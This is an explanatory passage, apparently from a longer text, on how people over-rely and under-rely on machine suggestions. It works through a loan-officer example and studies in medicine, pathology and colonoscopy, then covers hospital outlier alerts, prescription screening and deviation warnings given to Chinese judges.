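A loan officer's agreement with the program justifies giving it more control only if she still checks its suggestions. She over-relies on it when she accepts a wrong suggestion although her own judgement was right, or would have been, and under-relies on it when she keeps a wrong decision although the suggestion was right. The share of suggestions she accepts does not measure how often she makes either mistake.

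### Measuring reliance before and after a suggestion

The bank can detect over-reliance only if it knows what the officer would have decided alone. If she approves a bad loan after the program suggested "approve", the suggestion may have changed her mind about rejecting it, or she may have intended to approve it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which covers both cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish them by having people decide before and after seeing the advice.

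They leave out cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. With two labels, exactly one side is right in every remaining case. Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates:

- The adoption rate, which they call relative AI reliance, covers cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the advice.
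- The resistance rate, which they call relative self-reliance, covers cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Ideally, the adoption rate and the resistance rate would both be 1. Suppose the program disputes 30 of the officer's decisions. She was wrong on 20 of them and changes 15, so her adoption rate is 15/20, or 0.75. She was right on the other 10 and keeps her answer on 4, so her resistance rate is 4/10, or 0.40. She has corrected 15 errors and made 6 new ones. The bank's accuracy figures would show a net gain of 9 correct decisions, but not the 6 that she would have got right without the program.

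Simpler measures don't show them either. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a switch fraction, the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switches to the machine's answer. The officer's is 21/30, or 0.70. A colleague who corrected all 20 of her errors and gave up only one right answer would have the same switch fraction and a net gain of 19 right answers.

Comparing how often a person switches to right and to wrong advice shows whether she can tell them apart. This person switches 75% of the time when the advice is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so she is only slightly better at telling them apart than someone who accepts suggestions at random.

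Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answer for every disputed application. The bank can use closed loans with known outcomes. If the assistant's only purpose is to keep the officer consistent, the right answer is the label she gives on a careful second reading of the complete file, without a suggestion. Either way, the bank needs many disputes. If she kept 4 of 10 right answers, her true resistance rate could plausibly lie between 0.17 and 0.69.

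### Experiments with professionals and language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, and researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions attributed to a fictitious AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 test images, far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

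Newer experiments use working language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the assistant's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own answer.

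Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. Their adoption and resistance rates were both just over 64%, but they behaved very differently when a citation seemed to support the assistant's answer. The table compares them with the participants in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine:

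| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Hotel reviews, influential words highlighted | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |
| Physicians, all disputes | 64.3% | 35.4% | 28.9 points |
| Physicians, no citation seemed supportive | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26.0 points |
| Physicians, a citation seemed supportive | 76.9% | 65.2% | 11.7 points |

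The participants in the first row had a high resistance rate (about 72%) mostly because they were reluctant to switch at all. They switched almost as often after wrong advice as after right advice. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

The physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad, except when a citation seemed to support the answer. When one did, they gave up 15 of 23 right answers, compared with 2 of 25 when none did. These counts are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the citations at random, so a plausible wrong answer may both persuade a physician and make a cited passage look relevant. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the assistant, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

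Training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. That group scored about 14 percentage points lower than the group with unaltered suggestions, which scored 84.9%. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course reduced the errors' effect.

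Explanations have mixed effects. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. People who saw only a model's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. The model scored 60%. With explanations, people corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, the highest rate of any group but still less than half.

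In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by only 2.1 to 3.8 points. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which participants overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can check an argument about an LSAT question against the text. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. A loan officer can check whether an explanation states the applicant's income correctly, but not whether the applicant will repay.

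How much harm over-reliance causes also depends on how often the machine is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's detriment in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The overall rate was therefore low more because the model was accurate than because the pathologists were vigilant.

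Time pressure may worsen automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found this bias in about 7% of cases. It was no more frequent under time pressure, although there were too few such cases to rule out an increase. Time pressure did seem to shift people's answers further towards the wrong advice.

People can also rely too much on a machine when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI system failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The loan officer decides before the program responds, so a missing flag can't change the label she has just entered. But if she expects the program to catch her lapses, she may read the next file less carefully. Her adoption and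 resistance rates would not show this, because her first answers would already be worse. The bank has to compare the accuracy of those answers with a baseline from before the launch.

### How acceptance turns into authority

In a system that learns from the officer, every suggestion she accepts becomes a training label and improves the model's record. Suppose she and the model are each right on 800 of every 1,000 applications. Both are right on 680, only she is right on 120, only the model is right on 120, and both are wrong on 80. They disagree on 240, and the program questions her about all of them.

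She can't tell which suggestions are right. In the first batch she accepts half of them, which corrects 60 errors and creates 60 new ones. The program then updates the model and shows her how often its labels became final. The record looks good, so she accepts more suggestions in the next batch. For simplicity, suppose the model's accuracy stays at 80%, because the labels it learns from are no more accurate than before.

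| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed suggestions she accepts | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Final decisions that match the model | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Her first answers that become final | 88% | 83% | 78% |
| Her resistance rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First answers that match the model | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If the bank puts the machine in command once agreement reaches 90%, that happens after the second batch, even though accuracy has not improved. The model's record rises and hers falls, which raises the skepticism score. When the model disagrees with her and gives its own label a probability of 0.7, the score would be 0.35 with the records from the first batch and 0.45 with those from the third. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would now show her weak objections that it used to hold back.

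The bank also loses the benefit of having two different judges. If the officer could tell who was right in each disagreement, 92% of the final decisions would be correct. Once the machine decides alone, the 120 applications that only she would have got right become errors. Frank's simulation included an extreme case of this loop, in which a perfect expert accepted every suggestion and accuracy also fell.

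Scoring the model against her first answers would stop the promotion in this example, because its agreement with them stays at 76%. In practice, she may learn to anticipate the program's suggestions, which would raise this agreement too. Only loan outcomes or colleagues who have never used the program could then show whether her judgement had improved.

### When most of the returned cases have the same answer

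The machine can also affect the officer's judgement without suggesting anything, through its choice of cases to return. Pesenti and colleagues studied this with 226 people, who each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. The images were ones that a learning-to-defer program had passed to humans. Participants saw no machine predictions and received no feedback. The researchers varied only the mix:

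| Smooth galaxies in the set | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.72 | about 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.79 | about 0.65 | 0.66 |

People whose images came mostly from one class did worst on that class, so they made about ten more errors per hundred images (estimated from the overall averages) than people with an even mix.

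This is the reverse of what happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Students show a similar "test-taker's effect" when the correct exam answer is "C" several times in a row. In the lopsided sets, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. The researchers present this analysis as exploratory, so the drop in accuracy is better established than its cause.

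Programs that defer some cases to a person can easily send that person a disproportionate share of rare cases, because models are less sure about labels they have rarely seen. In one study, researchers tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class.

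Suppose a bank should reject 200 of its 1,000 applicants, and the machine returns 100 applications to the officer. If these include 45% of the applicants who should be rejected, she should reject 90 of the 100. After rejecting a dozen in a row, she may approve a weak applicant because another rejection seems unlikely.

The bank could tell her in advance that most returned applications will be rejections. Pesenti and colleagues propose this kind of warning but have not tested it, and it might push her towards rejecting the ten good applicants. Adding randomly chosen applications that the machine classified with high confidence would make the mix more even but take more of her time. The participants were online volunteers doing an unfamiliar task, so experienced officers may be less affected.

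### Does using AI erode skill?

Over-reliance could have a lasting effect if people lose the ability to decide well alone. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Sánchez reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those still done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

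The study was not randomized, and Sánchez notes that changes over time, seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

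| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate when the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced group did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, so a six-point drop would probably have shown up.

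The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using AI. But in their trial, some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over almost two years could have hidden a loss. Polyp size is also a doctor's estimate and a less established measure than adenoma detection.

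AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

For a bank, the Polish design more closely matches the human-in-command phase, because the officer uses the program every day. Her first answers show how well she decides alone, and the bank can test them on closed loans. But small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 80% to 75%, the bank would need about 1,100 test files from each period, so it would have to pool several officers' results. Detecting a drop to 65% would take only about 135 files from each period.

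### The cost of ignoring good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance but can cause more errors. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians changed 17 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice, but they also kept 61 wrong answers when the assistant had the right one. By these counts, the assistant alone would have scored 87.5%, while the physicians scored 82.6% with its help. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the team does better than either member alone, so the physicians' reliance was not appropriate by that standard.

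Sánchez describes a larger gap in a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or written poor prompts, but didn't test either explanation.

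Whether a bank should encourage caution or trust depends on how often the program's objections are right. The net gain from a set of disputes is

net gain = adoption rate × her wrong first answers − (1 − resistance rate) × her right first answers

The dermatology assistant was right in 171 of the 219 disputes in which one side had the correct answer. In the earlier loan example, a model that predicts the officer's usual label 90% of the time disagrees with 140 of her decisions, of which only 45 are lapses. The table applies the physicians' most cautious and most trusting behaviour to both sets of disputes:

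| | Dermatology (advice right in 171 of 219) | Loans (advice right in 45 of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: adoption 34%, resistance 92% | 54 more correct | 8 more correct |
| Trusting: adoption 77%, resistance 35% | 100 more correct | 27 fewer correct |

Trusting the program nearly doubles the benefit when its advice is usually right, but does harm when most of its objections are false alarms. The bank should therefore estimate how many of its objections are right before trying to make the officer more sceptical. If most are wrong, raising the program's threshold for questioning her may help more than warning her to be careful.

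### Countermeasures and what they cost

**Deciding first.** Recording the officer's judgement before she sees the suggestion makes it possible to measure over-reliance, but there is little evidence that this prevents it. The physicians in the dermatology study decided first and still gave up about a third of their right answers after wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which an AI system gave either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but people working with the AI system did not clearly do better than the system alone. Deciding first also means that the officer must work through every file, so the program saves her no time until it takes over the decisions.

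**Forced reflection.** A program can require the officer to examine the evidence or write down her reasons before she changes her answer. In the dermatology study, physicians had to judge every citation before revising their answers. This step didn't protect them when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without it. Investors spent more than eight minutes on average writing reasons for ExtendAI, with no proven improvement in their portfolios. Chanda and colleagues suggest marking whether a source proves an answer or merely concerns the same subject. At the bank, the program could ask the officer to confirm the one fact on which its objection depends. This would take seconds, but nobody has tested it.

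**Spot checks.** Random returns like Bridget's show how often the officer and the machine disagree when she decides independently. To measure her resistance to wrong advice, the bank can count how often she catches planted errors in closed files. If she resists 40 out of 100, her true rate is probably between 0.31 and 0.50, a much narrower range than 10 files would give. Testing 100 files at three minutes each takes five hours, and too many planted errors could teach her to distrust good suggestions. Sánchez proposes evaluating override rates and tests of unassisted skill as safety indicators, but says the proposal still needs testing.

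**Feedback on past advice.** People can learn how far to trust an assistant if they find out when it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were shown the right answer each time and adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy after a few questions. According to the paper, such prompt and clear feedback is rare outside the laboratory. A loan, for example, takes years to succeed or fail, and a borrower may default because of an illness that no officer could have foreseen. The bank can give officers faster feedback by having them practise on closed loans, provided the model makes the same kinds of error on those as on new applications.

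**Withholding advice selectively.** Giacchetta and colleagues used recorded human decisions from two tasks to test their program for deciding when to show people information. When people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, they were right about 79% of the time without a model's advice and 76% with it. Showing the advice on at most 30% of emails, chosen by the program, raised accuracy to about 81%. With noisy photographs, advice on every image raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and withholding it from some images added only about one percentage point. Withholding advice therefore helps most when the advice often misleads people.

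The researchers then ran two live studies with 545 participants, who each classified 20 emails or photographs and could receive advice on at most 6 or 14 of them. The program chose when to show advice to some participants, while others requested it themselves. Accuracy on photographs was 80% when the program chose and 77% when participants did (p = 0.025). On emails it was 82% and 83%, not a significant difference. Neither study included a group that always saw the advice, so the studies don't measure how much over-reliance is prevented by withholding it.

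The email study also shows how withholding advice can lead to under-reliance. On the emails the program selected for advice, people followed the advice 85% of the time when it appeared unrequested and 96% of the time when they had asked for it. If those who received unrequested advice had always followed it, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. Collecting the training data for such a program is also expensive.

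## Warnings about unusual decisions in hospitals and courts

Since the early 1980s, researchers have built programs that comment on doctors' decisions, and some Chinese courts have developed tools that warn judges about unusual rulings. Most of these systems compare a decision with a guideline or with what colleagues usually do, instead of learning one person's habits. They therefore encourage agreement with others rather than consistency with the person's own policy.

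When the loan officer's assistant shows her nine of her own approvals, she can see that she has departed from her usual standard. If it shows her instead that colleagues approved 94% of similar applicants, she may simply disagree with them. But comparing officers with their colleagues can reveal that one of them is always too strict, which a model of her own decisions can't do. Colleagues' combined judgement may also be a better guide than one person's, as it was for Goldberg's 29 psychologists.

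A program that learns from every colleague's past decisions has plenty of data on the first day, but it also learns any mistake that most of them make. If nearly everyone at a bank misreads the same field on a form, the program will warn the one officer who reads it correctly.

### Programs that criticised a doctor's plan

Early medical expert systems produced a diagnosis or treatment from a description of the patient. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes ATTENDING, an anaesthetics program that instead commented on the doctor's own plan for the patient. Miller saw social, medical and legal advantages in this over programs that in effect tell doctors how to practise. At the time, ATTENDING was in experimental use for teaching doctors training in anaesthesia.

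Its comments centred on risks and the trade-offs between them. Suppose a patient with asthma needs emergency surgery and has a full stomach. Quickly inserting a breathing tube protects the lungs from vomit, but it may set off an asthma attack if the patient is only lightly anaesthetised. Reasonable doctors may choose differently, so pointing out a risk that the plan doesn't address is more useful than calling the plan unusual.

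Such programs later became known as critics, a term that *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) traces to Miller. A critic needs both the problem and the person's own solution, whereas an expert system needs only the problem. People therefore keep control of the decision and don't have to accept or reject an answer they had no part in producing and may not understand. A critic can also work with incomplete knowledge, because it can point out one flaw without being able to solve the whole problem.

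Irandoust distinguishes two ways of evaluating a plan. A differential critic works out its own solution and comments on how the plan differs from it, much as skeptical learning does with a single label. An analytical critic looks for faults in the plan itself, as Frank does when it checks a decision against the supervisor's rules. According to the same review, people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than criticism from a colleague, because it stays private.

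Controlled tests of critiquing systems are rare. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) describes one in blood banking, where medical technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood to prevent a dangerous transfusion reaction. One group worked through four cases with AIDA, a critiquing expert system, and another group worked through the same cases with no decision support. The group with AIDA had a lower misdiagnosis rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than five times in a million if the program made no difference (p < 0.000005).

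This is strong evidence that AIDA reduced errors on those four cases, although a p-value doesn't measure the size of the reduction. Because the control group worked unaided, the experiment can't show whether criticism works better than a recommendation from the same program.

A critic is weakest when its knowledge is wrong or incomplete. A technologist who has already identified the antibodies can compare a mistaken comment with her own reasoning, which someone who only receives a finished answer can't do. That protection is limited, since answering first didn't stop the physicians in the dermatology study from accepting wrong advice. A builder who runs a trial of a critic should therefore include cases it handles badly and report those results separately.

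### How a program learns what is usual

Experts have to write a critic's rules by hand, which is slow and leaves gaps. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013) learned usual practice from hospital records instead. They assumed that decisions very unusual for a patient's condition would be mistakes often enough to justify an alert.

Their data covered 4,486 heart surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. The program learned from patients treated between 2002 and 2004, and the researchers tested it on patients from 2005 and 2006. It works as follows:

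1. At 8 a.m. each day, the program summarises the patient's record in 9,282 features, such as the latest platelet count, how quickly the count is changing and the time since the last dose of a drug.
2. A separate model for each laboratory test and each drug estimates the probability that doctors will order it in the next 24 hours.
3. The program gives what the doctors actually did an anomaly score, which is 1 minus the probability of that action.
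4. The next morning, the program scores the same action again using the updated record. The alert score is the lower of the two anomaly scores, and the program issues an alert if it is above a threshold.

Suppose doctors give heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to 96% of patients in a certain condition, but one such patient doesn't receive it. The probability of leaving it out is 0.04, so the anomaly score is 0.96. Overnight the patient's platelet count drops, and the model now estimates that doctors would leave heparin out half the time. The second score is therefore 0.50, and so is the alert score, which is the lower of the two. Using the lower score avoids alerts that newer information has made unnecessary, but it delays every alert until the next morning.

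With only two options, the anomaly score ranks disagreements in the same order as CINCER's measure of suspicion, which is the difference between the two labels' probabilities. For example, an action with a probability of 0.1 has an anomaly score of 0.9 and a difference of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Neither measure includes the past record of the model or the doctor.

Hauskrecht and colleagues instead removed weak models before the test. They showed each model pairs of patients, only one of whom had received the order, and kept the model if it chose correctly at least 68% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Between 57% and 68% of the models passed, depending on the type of alert.

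### Which alerts doctors found useful

Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 of the alerts. Three doctors read each one, and the researchers counted it as useful if at least two of them thought so. The table separates strong alerts, with scores of at least 0.8, from weaker ones:

| The program objected to | All alerts | Strong alerts | Weaker alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing laboratory test | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
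| A drug that doctors continued | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
| A missing drug | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |
| Any of these | 121 of 222 (55%) | 66 of 99 (67%) | 55 of 123 (45%) |

Strong alerts were more often useful in every row, but the differences for drugs are small and based on few cases. Part of the overall gap between strong and weaker alerts exists because most strong alerts concerned laboratory tests, where the program did best. However, a missing blood test is usually less serious than a missing drug.

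If the threshold were raised so that the program issued only the strong alerts in the table, the number that the doctors didn't find useful would fall from 101 to 33, a drop of two-thirds. But the program would also omit 55 of the 121 useful alerts, or 45%.

Other alerts had very low scores, because the researchers set the minimum as low as 0.15 to cover many kinds of action. A score of 0.15 means that the model gave the doctors' decision a probability of 0.85 on at least one of the two mornings. Skeptical learning would not trigger a challenge in that case, because the model's prediction matches the doctors' decision. Reviewers found only 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts useful.

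The doctors often disagreed about which alerts were useful. Agreement between pairs of reviewers (kappa) ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, so a different panel might have reached a noticeably different total. The researchers also chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates in a way that favoured high scores and patients with several alerts, so the share of useful alerts among all the candidates was probably lower than 55%. Because the doctors reviewed only alerts, the study can't show how many errors the program missed.

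Some of the useful alerts caught simple oversights. One patient had been taking a thyroid hormone before surgery, and the hospital ordered a week's supply. He stayed longer than expected, and nobody renewed the order. Another alert flagged a patient in shock who had low potassium but wasn't receiving any.

In a third case, the program issued an alert because a patient wasn't receiving heparin two days after heart surgery. He was back in surgery for persistent bleeding, which heparin would have made worse. Only the written progress notes mentioned this, and the program couldn't read them. A language model that reads the notes might prevent such alerts.

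Other false alerts came from treatment that unfolds over several days. One patient with a new mechanical heart valve was switching from heparin to warfarin. The program recommended stopping the warfarin because a blood test showed a strong effect, but patients with mechanical valves need a stronger effect than most. The program also raised alerts when doctors chose less common but acceptable alternatives, because it scored each drug separately and didn't account for substitutions.

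Results were similar in intensive care. *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* used records from 24,658 admissions. Doctors reviewed 250 alerts about missing drugs and 150 about missing laboratory tests, and judged 52% of the alerts correct. *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, a related study of missing drugs in intensive care, points out that unusual treatment may be intended and justified. It concludes that alerts would probably be too infrequent to disrupt work, but no doctor in the study received an alert while treating a patient.

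All these programs use past practice as their standard. A model trained on records from 2002 to 2004 will flag a better treatment that doctors adopt in 2005, and the first doctors to adopt it will receive the most alerts. A hospital can reduce this problem by retraining the models on recent records and listing the treatments it has deliberately changed, so that the program doesn't flag them.

### Unusual prescriptions

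MedAware, a commercial system, applies the same idea to medication. It estimates how likely a drug and dose are for a particular patient and flags very unlikely prescriptions. Unlike a list of forbidden combinations, it can flag errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as prescribing a drug that patients with the same diagnoses almost never take.

In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and Volodarskaya (2017) ran such a system on the records of 747,985 outpatients. It produced 15,693 alerts, or about one for every 48 patients. The researchers checked 300 of the alerts against the patients' charts and found that about 75% identified a possible medication error.

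*Better medicine through machine learning* reports that the charts supported three-quarters of the alerts and that 75% of those, not of all alerts, were clinically useful. About 56% of all alerts (0.75 × 0.75) were therefore useful, almost the same share as for the heart surgery patients.

A later study of MedAware's system had better results. According to MedCity News, the system flagged 10,668 potential errors, and researchers again reviewed a sample of 300. They judged 92% of the warnings accurate on the available data and 79.7% clinically valuable. They estimated that the system would have saved the hospital $1.3 million in healthcare costs, but this estimate extrapolates from the sample and assumes that the warnings would have prevented harm.

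Reviewing old charts can show whether an alert is reasonable, but not whether a busy doctor would read it and act on it. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a systematic review, summarises a study by Segal and colleagues, whose outlier system had a low false-positive rate, produced few alerts and led doctors to change later orders. This is better evidence of an effect on decisions than chart review provides, but it doesn't prove that patients were better off, since doctors may also follow wrong alerts.

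### When the standard is a guideline

A guideline is a firmer standard than common practice, but the program must first identify which patients the guideline covers. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* examines a program that looks for signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and alerts clinicians if a patient who may have it isn't receiving the gentle ventilation that guidelines recommend.

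Among 73 patients on ventilators, the program detected 87% of those with the condition but also flagged 66% of those without it. Many of the wrongly flagged patients were already receiving gentle ventilation, so only 38% of the false detections led to an alert. The published rates imply about 22 false detections and eight false alerts. A program that is quite poor at recognising a condition can therefore still interrupt people only occasionally if most of them already follow the guideline.

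In a survey, 68% of clinicians agreed that automated alerts fit the way they like to work. Among those who received no alert because their patient's treatment already followed the guideline, 35% would have liked one anyway. Some professionals may therefore value confirmation as well as criticism, though confirming every good decision would greatly increase the number of messages.

### Why people override alerts

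The high override rates for drug safety alerts mentioned earlier, which Hauskrecht and colleagues also cite, come from studies published before 2013. Those studies covered older systems, which typically used fixed rules, so the rates may not hold for newer software or for outlier alerts. There is little evidence on how often doctors override outlier alerts in daily use, because most studies of these alerts have used old records.

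When people get frequent low-quality alerts, they stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite false-alert rates of 86% to 99% for patient monitors. After checking 19 false alarms, a nurse has good reason to expect the twentieth alarm to be false and may dismiss it without looking. Hospitals sometimes turn off an alert rule because it raises too many false alarms, and then lose its correct warnings too.

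Doctors also override alerts for good reasons, as in the case of the patient who was bleeding after surgery, so an override rate includes both sound refusals and missed warnings. Hauskrecht and colleagues assume that the share of alerts doctors override is close to the share that are false. That assumption can be badly wrong if doctors have stopped reading the alerts.

A simple calculation gives the smallest possible number of missed warnings:

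useful alerts overridden ≥ useful alerts − accepted alerts

Suppose 55 of 100 alerts are useful and doctors accept 10. Even if all 10 were useful, the doctors overrode 45 of the 55 useful alerts, or 82%. If only 5 of the 100 alerts were useful, the same 90% override rate could be reasonable.

To interpret how often the loan officer declines objections, a bank can have colleagues review a random sample of the objections she declined, without telling them what she decided. It can also let her give a reason with one click, such as "the file contains other information" or "I have changed my standard".

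### Warnings to Chinese judges

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, promotes a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) explains that judges should apply the same criteria as in earlier cases, including those from their own court. The policy's stated purpose is effective supervision of trials.

The Diplomat (2019) describes two tools that rely on a national database of judgments. Many local courts were developing a system that shows judges the rulings in similar cases for reference before they decide. Some had also tried to build an "abnormal judgment warning", which responds when a ruling differs significantly from those in similar cases.

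The tools differ from court to court. *Smart Court Reform*, a chapter of a Leiden University doctoral thesis, explains that China typically sets the principles of a reform centrally and lets local bodies try out the details. In the city of Yibin, each court can choose in advance which kinds of case its platform will flag, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*. When it flags a case, the platform warns a higher court, where a person assesses the case and can guide the lower court through the same system.

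#### The case for equal treatment

The sentencing study mentioned earlier found that a defendant's sentence can depend heavily on which judge hears the case, and defendants don't choose their judge. A judge who is unusually severe may not know it, because judges rarely see how colleagues would have decided the same case.

The English edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on information technology in Chinese courts, argues that deviation warnings give judges a comparison that no individual could make alone. A judge can know only a limited number of cases, and institutional and regional barriers make it very difficult to treat similar cases alike across the country.

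#### The objection that warnings enforce conformity

The argument for equal treatment depends on which cases count as similar. Suppose a judge gives a short sentence to a man who stole money to pay for his child's medicine. Her sentence looks like a deviation if the program matches cases only by the amount stolen and previous convictions, but it may be ordinary if the program also matches them by motive. The University of Cologne blog article *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports that internal court authorities, not the law, often define what counts as a similar case.

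The article also describes alerts that appear when a draft ruling departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. Judges must justify the departure to the court's leaders before proceeding, which the article describes as a presumption against independent reasoning. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province complained of "multiple-choice justice", but their complaint was about a platform that drafts whole judgments, not just the alerts.

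Courts in many countries expect judges to explain unusual rulings, and a defender of the system could argue that they should. But judges usually give the explanation in the ruling itself, where the parties can read it and appeal. Under the arrangement the article describes, a judge has to persuade superiors before issuing the ruling. Irandoust expected people to tolerate the computer's criticism because it would stay between them and the computer, but here it is no longer private.

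Judges also get a warning when they make an exception without good reason, but not when they impose the usual sentence on someone who deserved an exception. If explaining an exception takes an hour and might displease a superior, judges will tend to make too few, even if the leaders approve every justified one.

Warnings can also narrow the standard over time. Suppose that judges' own sentences for a certain crime follow a bell curve with an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6. The program warns anyone more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and every judge who receives a warning moves the sentence just inside the limit. Each year, the program recalculates the limits from the previous year's final rulings:

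| Year | Sentences without a warning | Share of drafts that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 to 33.0 months | 13% |
| 2 | 16.1 to 31.9 months | 19% |
| 3 | 16.5 to 31.5 months | 21% |

The share levels off at about 23%. The judges' views haven't changed, but the program now flags drafts that it wouldn't have flagged in the first year. A court can prevent this by calculating the limits from the judges' first drafts, as long as the judges don't start writing those drafts to avoid a warning.

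#### What is known about the effects

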